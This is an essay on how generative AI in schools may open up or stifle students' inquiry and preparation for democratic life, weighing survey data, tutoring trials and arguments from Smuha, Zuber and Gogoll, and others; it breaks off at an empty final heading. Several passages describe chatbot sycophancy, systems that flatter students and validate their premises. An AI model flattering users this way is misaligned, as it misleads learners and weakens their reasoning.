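# AI in education, open inquiry and democratic life

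## How AI in schools could bear on democratic life

Generative AI systems produce text, images and computer code in response to requests in everyday language. Students took them up quickly after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could explain a poem, solve an equation or write a passable essay in seconds. Schools first worried about cheating, and many banned the tools for a while. Broader worries and hopes followed about how AI might affect students' preparation for democratic life. Democracies rely on schools to teach young people to read closely, weigh evidence, argue and listen, partly because they will go on to vote, sit on juries and live with decisions they opposed. Students now do a good deal of that reading and arguing with AI systems, and the habits they form may last beyond school.

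In *How to Rein in the Bad of AI*, Winthrop (2026) regards the attention to cheating as a distraction. She led a task force on AI in education at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. After she and her colleagues examined more than 400 studies and interviewed more than 500 students, teachers, parents and technologists, she concluded that how AI reaches children affects how well a society can raise its next generation of citizens.

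### From homework to citizenship in three links

Claims about how AI in schools could affect democratic life involve a chain of cause and effect over many years. The ways students use AI strengthen or weaken certain capacities, chiefly reasoning, empathy and the ability to take part in a discussion. Those capacities then affect how the students act as citizens as adults. Optimists and pessimists both rely on this chain, but they disagree about whether AI's effect is good or bad.

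In *The Broader Picture*, the legal scholar Smuha (2025) takes a pessimistic view. Students learn to think by reading and writing, and those who let a chatbot do both for them may end up less able to judge an argument, resist manipulation or hold the powerful to account, all of which democracy needs from its citizens. She adds that young people who turn to an agreeable chatbot get less practice with people who contradict them.

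AI in schools would affect democratic life through a series of steps, any of which can fail. One is how students actually use AI. A school may pay for a tutoring program designed to ask patient questions, while its students paste their assignments into ChatGPT at home. Predictions that students will have AI write their essays may be equally wrong about a class that mostly uses it to check algebra.

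The link between AI use and students' capacities is harder to test, because work done with AI can improve while the student learns nothing. The better measure is how well students perform without AI. Simple comparisons of heavy and light users can also mislead. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 56 percent of those who struggle to stay focused on assignments use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, against 45 percent of the rest. If heavy users score badly, their trouble focusing may have come before their AI use. Children also learn to argue outside schoolwork, at the dinner table or in a debating club, so a bad homework habit need not determine how well they learn to argue.

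The ability to reason well also does not determine how people act as citizens. Someone may reason well but not vote, or use that skill to defend what her party already believes. Others vote, march and organise all their lives without much skill at weighing evidence.

Effects also shrink as they pass along a causal chain. Suppose, as a made-up example, that heavy AI use lowers scores on a reasoning test by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), and that one standard deviation of reasoning goes with 0.2 standard deviations of adult civic participation. Heavy use would then lower participation by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. A difference that small might still matter across a whole electorate, but researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each of two groups for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. It is also too early for anyone to have followed a generation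 from AI-assisted homework into adult civic life, since a student who was 14 when ChatGPT came out had only reached 18 by the end of November 2026. Most of the evidence concerns a single link in the chain.

AI can affect democracy without weakening students' ability to reason. Smuha's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that follows the Communist Party's line on Taiwan. A student who reasons well could still accept a slanted account from such a system if she had no reason to doubt it.

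### Why democracies look to schools

The argument that democracy depends on schools is much older than AI. Horace Mann, who led the Massachusetts board of education from 1837, argued that a republic of ignorant voters could not last. The American philosopher John Dewey gave the classic statement of the argument in *Democracy and Education* (1916). He agreed that popular government fails when voters lack schooling, but called this the superficial explanation of why democracies value education. He saw democracy as more than a form of government, as "primarily a mode of associated living, of conjoint communicated experience".

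John Dewey proposed two tests for any group of people: how many and how varied are the interests its members knowingly share, and how freely does it deal with other groups? A gang of thieves fails both, since its members share little beyond the loot and must hide from everyone else. A democratic society does well on both because its members constantly have to take account of what other people are doing and why. On this view, schools serve democracy mostly by having children from different families work on things together, and only in small part by teaching lessons about the constitution.

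Dewey also argued that students learn to think by meeting a real problem, gathering information about it, coming up with a possible answer, taking responsibility for working that answer out, and then testing it. He denied that one person can hand a finished idea to another, because a listener who hasn't worked on the problem herself receives only another fact. If he was right, a chatbot that gives a student the conclusion removes the part of the exercise that teaches her. She still does that part herself if the chatbot only finds data she needs, such as rainfall records, or points out a case her answer doesn't account for.

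A modern list of what citizens need is much like his. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, argues that democracy depends on people who can form political beliefs with some independence, assess information, respond to disagreement without hostility, take part as equals and hold institutions to account.

Other theories of democracy ask less of citizens. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), defined democracy as a method of choosing leaders in which politicians compete for votes and the winners govern. He had a low opinion of how ordinary people reason about politics and saw no need to build the system on it. On this view, democracy needs free elections, a press that can criticise the government, and losers who leave office. Voters only have to decide, roughly, whether to keep the people in charge. A follower of Schumpeter could accept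 that chatbots make students worse at essays and see little danger to democracy in that, but would worry about AI that helped a ruling party rig a vote. Giovanola acknowledges that judgments about AI and democracy depend on the conception of democracy behind them. Even competition for votes needs a minimum of competence, because voters cannot reward or punish politicians over crime if they cannot find out whether it rose or which level of government runs the police.

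### Four terms

Cognitive offloading means using a tool to do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. People did it with shopping lists and calculators long before AI. A student who has a chatbot summarise a twenty-page court ruling in five lines offloads both the reading and the judgement about which parts matter. The term is neutral. In their literature review *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) note that offloading can support learning when it frees the mind for deeper reflection. For example, a student might let software format her footnotes and spend the time she saves on her argument.

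Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts or good judgement warrant. If a student writes that the voting age should stay at 18 because teenagers never follow the news, and asks a chatbot for comments, a sycophantic reply praises the clear thesis without questioning the word "never". This tendency comes partly from training, because developers adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Giovanola describes the result as systems that validate a user's premises instead of challenging them.

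AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system writes, changes, suggests or summarises the messages. For example, two students argue on the class forum about a new bus lane, and one has a chatbot make his angry reply courteous before he posts it. His classmate then reads words partly written by the chatbot, and may not know it. Asking a chatbot what bus lanes cost does not count, because the student is not communicating with another person.

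An open classroom climate is students' sense that they may raise controversial questions and disagree in class, and that they will hear several sides. For example, a history teacher presents the best case for and against reparations for slavery, and the one student who holds the unpopular view says so, expecting a fair hearing. Researchers in civic education have linked this climate to students' civic knowledge and their intention to vote. AI could strengthen it if teachers use a chatbot to prepare the side they find hardest to argue, or weaken it if students take their awkward questions to a chatbot at home instead of raising them in class.

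### Five roles for AI

"Using AI for school" covers very different activities. Teachers worry most about students having AI write their work for them. The student enters the question, the system writes the essay, and any thinking the student does comes afterwards, in editing. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into the company's search engine, completed every homework assignment the organisation's testers gave it.

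AI can instead tutor students by explaining ideas, setting practice questions and commenting on drafts, while the students still do the work. Winthrop reports that students in Singapore regularly get comments on punctuation and grammar from an educational AI, which leaves teachers free to respond to voice, style and argument.

A system can also argue with students by taking the other side, asking for evidence and questioning weak steps in their reasoning. Favero and colleagues describe Maike, a Socratic chatbot that teaches by asking critical questions instead of giving answers. This role is the furthest from sycophancy, and a general-purpose chatbot may not take it on unless the student asks.

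When an AI mediates between students, it might summarise what each half of a class thinks about a phone ban, or draft a statement that both halves could sign. This is AI-mediated communication and involves at least two people, whereas in the other roles a student is usually alone with the AI.

The last role is supplying information on public questions, such as what a carbon tax is, who is running for mayor, or why someone might oppose a border wall. Students often ask these questions outside any assignment, with no teacher to notice a mistake or an omission.

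Evidence about one role of AI transfers poorly to another. An algebra tutor that raises test scores gives no reason to expect that AI summaries will help students understand a classmate's religion. Yet a single product can play all of these roles within ten minutes, so "AI use" is an imprecise measure. Winthrop borrows a distinction between "narrow" AI, which developers build for one educational purpose such as essay feedback, and "wide" AI, the general chatbots that people can use for many purposes. Students mostly use the wide kind. Common Sense Media found that 68 percent of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use multi-purpose tools like ChatGPT, and 14 percent use purpose-built tutors.

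### How many students use AI, and for what

The best-known figure for students' use of AI comes from the College Board, the American organisation behind the SAT university entrance test. *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reported that 84 percent of high school students used generative AI for schoolwork in May 2025, up from 79 percent in January. Each survey covered about 600 students, the results were not weighted to match the national population, and the 84 percent includes everyone who answered "rarely". The share who used AI often or sometimes ranged from 52 to 61 percent over the first half of that year.

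Other surveys came out lower. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025, found that 54 percent had ever used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. Its sample was younger, and it asked only about chatbots. The research institute RAND asked the same question about homework twice, in May and December 2025, and found a steep rise. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, use went from 49 to 63 percent among high school students and from 30 to 46 percent among middle school students. The newest national figure is from the spring of 2026, when Common Sense Media found that 70 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds used AI for schoolwork. The surveys differ in wording and age group, so their figures cannot be combined into a single trend, but together they indicate that a majority of American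 teenagers use AI for school.

In the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries, 46 percent of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, which reports on a test taken by more than 760,000 fifteen-year-olds in 91 countries and economies. About one in five students uses AI for schoolwork almost every day, according to a chapter of the same results, *Student school life and beyond*. The share who say they both check the credibility of their sources and trust scientific evidence over common sense is also 46 percent, so fewer than half bring both habits to what a chatbot tells them.

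The numbers are higher still at university. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, cite surveys in which 57 percent of American undergraduates use AI weekly and 88 percent of British ones use it for assessed work. In their own survey, which includes 1,201 students at Dartmouth College and 1,003 from other American colleges, students said that their peers misuse AI much more than they do themselves. This is a reason to distrust such self-reports, since students either understate their own misuse or overestimate that of their peers.

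For democratic life, what students do with AI matters more than how many use it. Only one in ten teenagers surveyed by Pew did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. In Common Sense Media's spring survey, 25 percent of users had used an AI answer unchanged, 31 percent had reworded one to sound like themselves, and 35 percent had improved one with what they knew. Users could choose several answers, and 63 percent chose at least one of these three. *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), Common Sense Media's press release for the survey, counts all of them as offloading their thinking, which is harsh on students who improved the AI's answer. The same survey found that 77 percent used AI for help other than direct answers, such as brainstorming or getting feedback on an answer they had already written.

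Nearly all of this use is writing and tutoring. About one in five teenagers in Pew's survey had got news from a chatbot. The closest figure on practice in dealing with other people comes from Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, in which 40 percent of AI users had rehearsed conversations or social skills with it. Arguing over a public question and mediating between classmates are the roles that bear most directly on democratic discussion, but they hardly appear in the surveys, and researchers know about them mainly from experiments.

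## The case that AI will open up inquiry

People who are hopeful about AI in the classroom, including philosophers, teachers and founders of educational software projects, mostly have in mind things students rarely do with it, such as arguing with a chatbot or asking it for the other side of a dispute. They start from complaints people already had about classrooms before ChatGPT, and they think AI could remove obstacles to inquiry. Inquiry here means asking a question, weighing evidence and objections, and being ready to change one's answer.

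### Students who keep quiet

One of those complaints is that students are afraid to speak. Heterodox Academy, an American association of academics that campaigns for open debate at universities, reports in *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* that 89 percent of students are reluctant to discuss at least one important controversial topic in class. They fear conflict, judgement or a lower grade. In a large class, a few confident students do the talking, and those with unpopular views stay silent.

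A student can try out an idea on a chatbot without risking gossip or a bad grade. If she suspects that rent control does more harm than good, she can test her argument late at night, find out which parts fail, and bring the rest to class.

The 89 percent is too high for students in general. It seems to come from surveys of 5,203 undergraduates between 2019 and 2022. For *The Universal Problem of Campus Expression*, Jones, Price and colleagues (2024) gave each student a reluctance score, adjusted for how shy the student was about uncontroversial topics. In their companion document, *Data and Methods*, 52.4 percent of students with scores close to the average were reluctant to discuss at least one of politics, race, religion and gender. Among students about one standard deviation more reluctant than average, the figure was 89.4 percent.

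In Heterodox Academy's *Reluctance to Discuss Controversial Issues on Campus*, Jones and Arnold (2024) found that 79 percent of all 4,730 undergraduates surveyed were at least somewhat reluctant to discuss one or more of ten topics. That figure includes students who were reluctant to discuss only one. The survey ran in late 2023, weeks after the war in Gaza began, and students were most often reluctant to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict (47 percent). Fifteen percent were reluctant to discuss even an ordinary course topic.

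Other polls find students more comfortable speaking up. In North Dakota State University's *2025 American College Student Freedom, Progress and Flourishing Survey*, 71 percent of students were somewhat or very comfortable giving their opinion on a controversial topic in class. Most of the more than 2,000 bachelor's students Gallup interviewed for *Beyond the Headlines* felt free to express their views, including on race, religion and politics. Samuel Abrams, a professor at Sarah Lawrence College, objected that Gallup was "measuring the wrong thing", according to The College Fix's *Scholars say Gallup survey claiming conservative students don't self-censor has defects*. The free-speech group FIRE, which has surveyed almost 300,000 undergraduates over six years, concludes in its *2026 College Free Speech Rankings* that students are reluctant to speak their minds.

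Much of this disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. A student can be comfortable discussing most controversial subjects and still dread one of them, so she could answer truthfully and be counted in both the 71 percent and the 79 percent. The premise still holds in a weaker form, since many students hold something back, though most don't stay silent about everything. All of these surveys cover college students, so they are a poor guide to a class of 14-year-olds.

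For this argument, what the reluctant students fear matters more than how many of them there are. Jones, Arnold and Tenhundfeld (2024) asked them about their fears in *What Students Fear vs. What Happens When Students Discuss Controversial Topics*. About half expected classmates to criticise them behind their backs after class, 52 percent feared that other students "would voice disagreement or want to debate", and 27 percent expected the instructor to mark them down. Only 13 percent said they had ever faced anything like a reprimand, a formal complaint or a hostile post, though that number may be low because they kept quiet.

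Students talking to a private chatbot don't have to worry about gossip or grades. This may not help students who dread disagreement, because a sycophantic chatbot will rarely disagree with them, and they can close the window on one that does. The argument that chatbots will open up inquiry also assumes that trying out a view in private makes people readier to defend it in public. That is plausible, just as practising a speech alone helps with giving it. It's also possible that students who are comfortable talking politics with a chatbot will see even less reason to speak up in class.

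### The price of a good question

Teachers have known since Socrates that patient questioning makes people think harder, but most schools can't afford it. Simon Cullen, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, taught a course called Dangerous Ideas in Science and Society in which undergraduates had guided discussions of controversial topics. With a 15-person teaching staff, he could take at most a few hundred students a semester, and wages for assistants and graders came to around $40,000. Hundreds more students were on the waiting list. Cullen and DiBella explain in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that this is why they built Sway, a chat platform on which an AI guides two students who disagree. A commenter objected that universities should pay people to do this work. Cullen replied that hiring 15 more assistants is rarely an option.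 The usual choices are to keep the class small or to teach a large one without regular guided discussion.

Salman Khan has made the same argument for whole school systems. He founded Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons and exercises online, and in 2023 it released Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks questions and gives hints rather than answers. In a talk that year he promised "every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor". He cited a 1984 study by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported that one-to-one tutoring raised results by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 98 percent of an ordinary class. Later research has found smaller effects. Oreopoulos, in *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning*, cites a review of 96 randomised trials in which tutoring by people raised test scores by 0.37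 standard deviations on average, which would lift the same student above about 64 percent. That would still be a large gain from software that costs little per student.

An AI tutor's questions help only if students answer them. Over two school years, Philip Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Nina Low gave middle school students in Tennessee who were behind in mathematics access to the AI tutor Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that 96 percent of the students tried it at least once. But the median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that many students tried to get the answer from the tutor and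 largely stopped using it when it wouldn't give one.

Khan accepts much of this. In Star-Telegram's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he called the first Khanmigo "a non-event" for a lot of students and compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to come over. "Some will; most won't," he said. But in his 2026 statement *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he denies that AI tutoring has failed. He writes that the students who did engage got a tutor that probed their reasoning and pushed back on fallacies. He now wants "cognitive onloading", the reverse of cognitive offloading. The new Khanmigo sits inside the exercises, prompts students to explain how they reached an answer, and offers help when they get a problem wrong, without waiting for them to ask.

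This is a sensible revision, and it changes the argument. AI was originally supposed to remove the cost of a tutor, but cost turned out to be only one of the obstacles. A human tutor also notices when a student has gone quiet, and is harder to ignore than a chat window. Oreopoulos and Low suspect that "human attention is the key ingredient" in personalised learning, as quoted by Chalkbeat, an education news site. Their students were doing remedial mathematics, and teenagers may be keener to argue about immigration. But a student with an essay on immigration due tomorrow also wants an answer rather than a discussion.

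### Students whom class discussion leaves out

Class discussion favours quick, fluent talkers. A girl who arrived from Honduras last year may have a lot to say about immigration law but miss her chance to speak while she searches for the English word. Heafner and Maxwell (2025), in *CIVIC*, a framework for using AI in history and civics lessons, expect generative AI to help students like her, and students with disabilities, through translation, text-to-speech and feedback suited to their needs. They also think AI can show a class perspectives that textbooks often leave out.

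DiBella adds that online conversation is the only practical kind for many disabled people, and he thinks it is exclusionary to treat in-person conversation as the goal that all other talk should serve. Online discussion also gives shy students more time to work out what to say. One student who used Sway liked having more time to organise an opinion when typing than when speaking in class.

Khan argues that well-off families will always find good tutors, so schools that ban AI deny "under-resourced students the very tools that can level the playing field."

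Heafner and Maxwell acknowledge that students in poor districts may lack the devices and connections they need, and that AI systems may offer distorted perspectives because they learn from material that repeats old stereotypes. Even where every student has the tool, confident students may get more out of it. Kristen Musall, an Indiana geometry teacher and early tester of Khanmigo, told Chalkbeat that a few of her most advanced students had used AI to learn new topics, while more students were using it to find answers. All the students in the Tennessee trial were below grade level and, as Khan notes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, more than a quarter had a special education designation. The argument that AI will open up inquiry is about students like these, but access alone did not get them talking to the tutor.

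Including a student can mean helping her learn or helping her classmates hear from her. If the girl from Honduras drafts her point in Spanish, has AI translate it, and reads it to the class, her classmates hear an argument they would have missed. If she discusses immigration with a chatbot in Spanish while the class discusses it in English, she gets a better lesson, but her classmates still don't hear from her. By Dewey's test of a democratic group, which is how many interests its members knowingly share, only the first is progress. The case that AI will open up inquiry is strongest for uses that end in something another student hears or reads.

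### The other side's case

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question know little even of that, since they can't say why the other side is wrong. Few students live among people who can state every opposing view well. A teenager may never have met an articulate supporter of gun control if everyone in her town hunts, or an articulate opponent if she lives in a city. She can now ask a chatbot for the best argument against what she believes, then ask what evidence would settle the matter, and continue for as long as she likes. Stenbom and Garrison (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Communities of Inquiry*, suggest having students use AI to generate counterarguments and bring them into class discussion.

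A chatbot that can write a passable essay for one side of a debate can also write one for the other, so this argument depends mainly on whether students want to see the opposing case. Few people look for reasons to think they are wrong, and a student who asks a chatbot to improve her essay against gun control will usually get a better essay against gun control. A teacher can solve this by requiring students to ask for the opposing case, but then any gain in open inquiry is due at least partly to the assignment.

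In the same passage, however, Mill says that hearing opponents' arguments from one's own teachers is not enough, and that one must hear them from people who believe them and defend them in earnest. A chatbot believes neither side, or at least will argue either on request. An insincere objection works as well as a sincere one for finding the weak step in a student's reasoning, but it does less to teach her that a decent person could hold the opposing view, which may be the more important lesson for a citizen.

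Some questions also don't have two good sides. Patrick Lin, commenting on Cullen and DiBella's article, asked whether an AI could tell when a dispute has no reasonable common ground, such as one over the thesis that some group of people is subhuman. A system that will produce the best case for anything can make a settled question look open. Lin tentatively suggests that the instructor should set the thesis, which again means that a teacher mediates the student's use of AI.

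### Schools as they were

In *AI Didn't Destroy Critical Thinking. We Did* (2026), an essay in *Education Next*, Dan Sarofian-Butin, a professor of education at Merrimack College, argues that AI exposed how badly schools were teaching students to think. He is responding to a consensus that AI is bad for students. In a national survey of American faculty, 95 percent thought AI would make students rely on it too much and 90 percent thought it would weaken their critical thinking, and Winthrop's task force at Brookings judged that the risks of AI in education overshadow its benefits. Sarofian-Butin replies that students were not doing well before AI either. Before ChatGPT, national tests showed that only a small share of American students read and wrote proficiently, and two scholars had called college students "academically adrift".

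His evidence is a little weaker than he makes it sound. "Proficient" on the national tests is well above a bare pass. Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa found in *Academically Adrift* (2011) that 36 percent of students made no significant gain on a test of reasoning and writing over four years of college, which is a bad result, but most students did improve. The general point still holds. Anyone who says that AI is ruining critical thinking has to say what it was like before, and Heterodox Academy was documenting nervous, silent students as early as 2019.

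Low scores before AI do not show that AI will raise them. If students scored 40 out of 100 on a reasoning test before ChatGPT, they could score 45 or 30 afterwards. Poor teaching may even make AI more dangerous, since students who never learned to check an argument are less able to check a chatbot's. To measure AI's effect, researchers need to compare students who use it with similar students who get the schooling they would otherwise have had. Oreopoulos and Low compared students on Khan Academy with a group that kept its usual remedial lessons. The Khan Academy students did modestly better, by about as much as earlier studies had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

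Sarofian-Butin's one piece of positive evidence is his own course, where he teaches 70 students to use AI as a daily tutor, a Socratic partner and a writing mentor. One student wrote that the course taught "how to think rather than what to think". There is no comparison group, and students may not be candid with the person who grades them. But he also admits that AI had earlier turned the same classroom into a "transactional mirage of learning", so bad that he was ready to quit. If his account is right, he got both results with much the same technology, and the difference was how he taught with it. That supports his advice to teachers much more than any claim about what AI will do in schools where teachers don't follow it.

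### A class that checks the machine together

Most of these arguments are about a student alone with a chatbot, but Stefan Stenbom and Randy Garrison, who study online learning, start with groups. They use the Community of Inquiry framework, which Garrison and colleagues developed around 2000 from the ideas of Dewey and others. It holds that good group learning needs teaching that gives the discussion direction, enough trust for people to speak openly, and sustained thinking about a problem.

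Their proposal depends on shared metacognition. Metacognition is awareness and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that one hasn't understood a paragraph and rereading it. In a group, people can do this for each other as well as for themselves. Suppose four students are deciding whether their town should sell its golf course for housing. One realises that she has assumed the new homes would be cheap (she monitors her own thinking) and looks up prices (she manages it). Another tells a classmate that his traffic figures come from a much bigger city, and the group agrees to drop them and split up the search for better ones. Then they ask a chatbot for the strongest objection to the sale, and it replies that the course soaks up floodwater. The group treats this reply like the traffic figures, as a claim that may be wrong, and someone checks the flood maps.

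AI could enter such a group in five roles, according to Stenbom and Garrison:

- helping the teacher to design the activity
- serving as a reference that students consult
- advising the teacher about the discussion, for example about who has gone quiet
- joining the discussion as a fictional student or teacher
- acting as one student's long-term partner in inquiry

They warn about most of these. Software that profiles students may reinforce stereotypes, an artificial classmate may make the discussion feel less human, and a student with an AI partner of their own may stop working with other students. They still expect AI to help, as long as the group keeps questioning what it produces.

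Stenbom and Garrison offer a theory and have not tested it with students. It answers a worry that the other arguments leave open, because three other students could catch a mistake that one tired student would accept. But this works only if the others speak up. A group has no shared reflection if its members split the work and paste in four chatbot answers, or if everybody is too polite to question the traffic figures. Students would have to contradict one another out loud, and half of Heterodox Academy's reluctant students were afraid to do that.

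## The case that AI will stifle inquiry

A group checking a chatbot's answers needs members who can spot a weak claim and will point it out. Pessimists expect heavy use of AI to leave schools with fewer such students. Smuha describes three ways this could happen: students do less of their own reading and writing, they get less practice with people who disagree with them, and whoever runs the systems gains influence over what students come to believe.

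### Writing as a way of thinking

People often find, when they write out an opinion, that it isn't quite what they thought. Suppose a student sets out to argue that her town should ban wood stoves because the smoke harms the neighbours. When she has to say whom the ban covers, she remembers the farms that have no other heating, and she ends up defending a ban in the town centre only. A chatbot would have given her a smoother essay in favour of the full ban, and she would still hold her original view. This is why Smuha thinks the process of writing matters far more than the text it produces. She says the same of reading, which students skip when a chatbot summarises the text for them.

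Zuber and Gogoll (2023) set out an early version of this worry in *Vox Populi, Vox ChatGPT* and called it the Substitution argument. They rely on Kant's account of judgement, the ability to see which rule or reason fits a case. Rules cannot teach this ability, because applying them requires it. People acquire it only through practice, and writing out arguments is one of the main ways schools provide that practice. Students who have a machine do the arguing lose that practice.

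However, people also exercise judgement without writing. They reasoned long before most of them could write, and a student who has AI draft her chemistry report may still argue about politics with her brother. Smuha also grants that handing over writing is usually harmless when the process matters little. Her argument applies best to students who, apart from the school essay, never have to follow an argument to its end during the week.

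### The vicious circle

In Smuha's account, relying on AI leads students to rely on it more. Students need judgement to tell when a chatbot is helping them and when it is thinking for them, and they gain that judgement only through experience. Those who lack it, feel insecure or face heavy pressure to perform turn to the chatbot. They then practise less, so their skills stay weak and they remain insecure, which leads them to turn to it again. Smuha remarks that this cycle is convenient for the companies that sell the systems.

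Favero and colleagues describe nearly the same cycle, in which students with little confidence use AI to avoid challenges and lose more confidence by avoiding them. The Brookings task force led by Winthrop found another motive. In *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?*, Winthrop (2026) quotes its finding that students who hand their thinking to AI get good grades and save time, and so hand over more. This cycle could affect confident students too, and it calls for a different remedy. Encouragement might help a student who doubts herself, but a student who gets an A for ten minutes' work will probably keep using AI this way until her grades drop.

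If insecurity drives the circle, it should hurt weak students most. The Brookings report *AI's future for students is in our hands* similarly predicts that privileged students will be more likely to use AI to extend what they can do, while disadvantaged students risk using it in place of their own thinking. Khan hopes that AI tutors will narrow the gap between students, but on this view chatbots would widen it.

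A self-reinforcing habit can still level off. Suppose a student gives a chatbot 10 percent of her writing, and the practice she misses shakes her confidence enough that she gives it another 5 percent, then another 2.5, and so on. Her reliance settles at 20 percent. If each step were as large as the one before, she would end up handing over everything. Smuha offers no measurements that would distinguish these cases. A single survey would show only that insecure students use AI more, which would be true even if AI had no effect on their confidence. To distinguish them, researchers would have to follow the same students over several years.

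### The calculator comparison

Defenders of AI in schools often answer the worry about writing by pointing to calculators. Teachers still show children how to add and multiply by hand, then let them use a calculator for harder sums once they have learned. Few people think this ruined mathematics, so schools could teach students to write and then let them use AI.

The record on calculators is fairly reassuring. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average students often improved them. But in fourth grade, when children are about nine and still mastering arithmetic, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

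Smuha rejects the comparison with calculators because generative AI takes over reading and writing, which are bound up with critical thinking and with judgements about what is valuable. A calculator does one step of a problem, and the student still has to decide which sum to do and what the answer means. But a student who asks a chatbot whether the town should ban wood stoves can get a framing of the question, the considerations, the weighing and a verdict in a single reply.

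Calculators are also reliable, so people rarely need to question them, but Zuber and Gogoll point out that a chatbot's answer needs careful checking. A pupil who knows that 19 × 21 is about 400 will notice if she mistypes it and gets 3,990. To notice that a chatbot's essay on immigration leaves out the best argument on one side, she needs to know something about immigration and about arguments, much of which she would normally have learned by writing such essays.

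Both sides can agree with much of this, because the history of calculators also supports learning first and delegating later. Zuber and Gogoll say that what matters is whether a person hands over a task before or after mastering it, and that it can be foolish to keep doing by hand what one already does well. Winthrop makes the same distinction when she chooses the term "cognitive stunting" over "cognitive decline", because adults who use AI are handing over skills they have, while children may never build them. According to the editor's note on her essay, an AI tool searched for sources and did light copyediting. Her argument leaves room for this use because she could judge what the tool gave her.

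The comparison therefore holds for students who already have the skill. A law student who has read two hundred judgments loses little if a chatbot summarises the next one, and she will probably notice if the summary gets the ruling backwards. One of Smuha's readers, Paulinyi, commented that for trained people AI can replace help that used to depend on an institution, such as repeated revision and exposure to counterarguments.

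It is harder to say when a student has the skill. A teacher can check in an afternoon whether a child can do long division, but there is no clear point at which someone has finished learning judgement, and someone who has it in law may lack it in statistics. Zuber and Gogoll say that finding out when a talent becomes a dependable skill will take years of empirical research. They also cite earlier work which found that people lose cognitive skills especially easily, and Smuha thinks adults too must keep training. If so, even the law student should read some court judgments herself.

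### Company that never argues back

Smuha says young people find the awkward parts of human relationships especially hard. Friends are busy, they disagree, and sometimes they reject you. Chatbots are always available and seem to understand, and their makers add humanlike touches such as a "Hmm…" or the dots that show someone typing. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in 2025, many people who had become emotionally dependent on one of them were distressed.

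Smuha argues that people learn to live with those who think differently by dealing with them. Schools matter here because, as Brookings says in its recommendations, they are one of the main places in almost every country where children meet people from outside their family and neighbourhood. A student who takes every awkward question to a chatbot can attend such a school and still get little practice in dealing with people who think differently.

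Optimists think the same lack of friction helps nervous students, and it may help those who go on to bring their views to class. Smuha's claim that chatbots "always agree" is too strong. They tend towards sycophancy, but they will raise objections if students ask. Friction doesn't reliably teach tolerance either, since a teenager whose classmates mock her for her views may learn only to keep quiet.

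Smuha worries about political influence from the companies that build chatbots and the governments that pressure them. In the summer of 2025 the White House issued an order against what it called "woke AI", and she says some American companies moved quickly to comply. Because most of the big providers are American, pressure from the US government could affect students in many countries. Students would face this danger even if they didn't become worse at thinking, but it would grow if they did, because people who rarely weigh arguments or encounter disagreement are easier to influence.

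### Whose words and whose facts

Zuber and Gogoll added two more arguments in 2023. Their Authenticity argument is that people in conversation take for granted that others mean what they say and will answer for it, and AI makes this doubtful. AI can confuse the speaker too, since someone who wrote the prompt easily comes to feel that she wrote the answer. They mention Vanderbilt University, which used ChatGPT to write a message of condolence after a mass shooting at another university. People who learned of this felt betrayed and thought it inappropriate, because the message seemed to lack personal connection and empathy.

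Suppose a student reads out a chatbot's polished case against affirmative action, and can't answer when a classmate asks why she thinks fairness means ignoring race. Nobody in the room holds the view as she presented it, so nobody can defend it or change their mind about it. But people have always borrowed arguments from newspapers, parents and party leaflets, and politicians read out speeches that others wrote. A borrowed argument becomes a person's own when she can defend it against objections. A student who questions a chatbot until she understands its argument has done more to make it her own than one who repeats her father's opinion.

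The Facts argument is about trust in information. ChatGPT looked to many people like an encyclopedia, but it often cited no sources or invented them, and readers had no editor to hold responsible for its mistakes. People also used to take careful prose as a sign that someone had put in effort, and ChatGPT made that sign less reliable. Chatbots now routinely search the web and link to what they find, so the complaint about sources is weaker than it was in 2023. But they also write better, so careful prose is an even less reliable sign of effort.

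The Substitution argument, unlike the complaint about sources, gets stronger as AI improves. Students have more reason to hand over their essays to a system that writes better than they do, and they are less likely to catch its mistakes, which are rarer and subtler. Zuber and Gogoll themselves don't want to keep AI out of classrooms. They suggest that children could practise arguing with it under a teacher's guidance until their own reasoning improves.

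### The Brookings premortem

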